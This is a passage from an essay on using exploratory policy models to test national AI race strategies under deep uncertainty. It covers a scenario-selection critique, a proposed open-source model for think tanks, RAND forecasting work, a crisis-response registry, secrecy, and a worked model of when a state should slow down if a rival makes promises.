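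In the comments on the introductory article, *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a reader objected that the choice of scenarios would be arbitrary. The author agreed, but pointed to research on selecting scenarios and to the socioeconomic scenarios that climate experts write by hand. The climate example is only partly reassuring, because the IPCC's collection of scenarios came to rely heavily on one middle-of-the-road story.

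In 2026, someone proposing a similar project had still seen no computational exploratory modeling in AI governance. They proposed an open-source model that think tanks could adapt to test their plans against shocks such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, perhaps with help from a consultancy. They warned that if several think tanks adapted one model, they might all miss the same things, whereas their separate mistakes now have some chance of canceling out. They also warned that AI companies could use a public version to predict what safety groups would do and reach officials first.

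The proposer thought the benefits outweighed the danger of shared mistakes and that it was too early to worry much about companies exploiting the model. But the risk of exploitation was a reason for a consultancy to keep its code private. Outsiders could not then rerun the model, which would also make it harder to criticize.

RAND has approached AI mainly through forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) reviews methods for predicting when AGI will arrive. It advises planners to use forecasts to prepare for a range of futures instead of optimizing for one date, and calls for independent experts to attack the main assumptions of influential models. It also finds that people in the same organization often reach very different conclusions from the same data, which supports Lempert's view that waiting for agreement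 on assumptions is impractical. But it doesn't test AI race strategies across an ensemble.

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasters should be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. They also disclose that three language models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did the primary drafting of their text, while people directed, checked and revised it. Readers can reasonably ask whether this is consistent with their advice, and could not have asked without the disclosure.

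*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) borrows RDM's way of thinking without running a model. It proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what would trigger them to act in various crises, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They wouldn't have to agree on how likely any crisis was. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and a company that ignored its own trigger could forfeit a bond.

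Mengesha cites experiments based on climate negotiations, in which cooperation collapsed when players didn't know exactly where a catastrophic threshold lay, even though they preferred to cooperate. Showing rivals how uncertain the danger is could therefore make restraint harder, which is a problem for defenders of openness. Mengesha thinks uncertainty about what others would do discouraged the players, so stating responses in advance might help. He acknowledges that companies gain bargaining power by keeping their intentions ambiguous. His registry might also share the plans only with the authority and the organizations involved, so those organizations could dispute one another's assumptions but the public could not.

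The research group Modeling Cooperation has published an interactive race model. It comes closest to letting outsiders change an assumption and see what happens, but exploring one model is much more limited than comparing strategies across several.

### Secrets, interested developers and an absent rival

An AI race would make some of these conditions much harder to meet. Governments and companies keep their most advanced capabilities secret, along with much of what they know about their rivals. A government could therefore publish a study based on rough public estimates but make its decision using better, secret ones.

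Publishing the conditions under which the advice changes would still help. With h at 1 in the original worked model, outsiders can check that slowing requires r above 0.7 and argue about the equations behind that threshold. If a minister says that r is 0.5 according to secret intelligence, outsiders can't check that estimate, but they know which claim the decision depends on. Knowing this helps a legislative committee with access to the intelligence much more than it helps everyone else.

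AI developers create a similar problem for a, the chance that racing causes a catastrophe. Suppose r is 0.8 and h is 1, so slowing has an expected loss of 0.2. If a is 0.3, the state should slow. If a developer persuades officials that its precautions reduce a to 0.1, the state should race. Anyone can put both values into the model and see that the answer changes. But to show that 0.1 is wrong, they would need evidence that the developer holds, and the developer may profit from a decision to race.

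Sarma and colleagues recognize this difficulty in measuring how far AI systems are automating AI research. They think the leading laboratories are best placed to measure it, but may not want to share the results because they worry about competition, regulation or their reputation. Outsiders who had to rely on indirect signs would get far less reliable answers. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment left outsiders in much the same position. A policy model can also be closed when no national secrets are involved. Lo Piano and colleagues describe how outsiders could not examine a proprietary model used to test European policies on childhood obesity.

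The rival state is a harder case. Lempert's approach relies on bringing the parties together, but the rival, which knows more about r than anyone else, may refuse to take part. Even if it took part, it would have a reason to mislead the others, because it might win the race if they slowed down.

Suppose officials think the rival is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that it would reciprocate with probability 0.9 if sincere and 0.2 if insincere. The overall probability, r, is then 0.55, so the state should race if h is 1. The rival then promises to slow down. If a sincere rival would always make this promise, the state should change its mind only if an insincere rival would make it less than 40 per cent of the time. An insincere rival loses little by promising, so it would probably do so more often than that. Inspections would make the promise harder to fake, but they need the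 rival's consent.

Publishing the analysis might help an insincere rival, which would learn how confident the state had to be before slowing down. A government might therefore have a good security reason to withhold the analysis, even if it wanted to be open with its own citizens.

### Small models and a short deadline

Time may run out before people can dispute much. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years. If these forecasters are right, much of the preparation that the RAND team recommends could come too late. Suppose each round of debate takes six weeks, with critics reading a study and objecting, and the analysts replying and revising it. A government with six months to decide would have time for about four rounds. A large AI company could pay people to take part in all of them, while a small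 country or charity might struggle to join one.

Letting outsiders rerun the model should be easier for an AI race than it was for the Colorado River. The Bureau of Reclamation's online tool needed a simulation of a whole river system, whereas most published race models consist of a few equations, and the worked model would fit in a spreadsheet. A reader who disagrees with the value of *a* can change one cell and see how high *r* would then have to be.

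Small public models could also let people join the debate even if their governments refuse to talk. A researcher in the rival state could download one, replace the assumptions about that state and publish the result without officially representing anyone. The revised model could show that foreign analysts had misunderstood the rival government's incentives, for example by seeing hostility where local experts saw fear of being left behind, though it wouldn't reveal that government's intentions. Researchers could start this work well before a crisis, when there is more time to find errors and decide what evidence would change the advice.

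Critics could rerun a published model of an AI race and explain a serious mistake they found in it, but officials might have no obligation to answer. Nevada could go to court over the alternatives that officials had considered for the Colorado River, but no comparable law seems to cover a government's decision to race for advanced AI.
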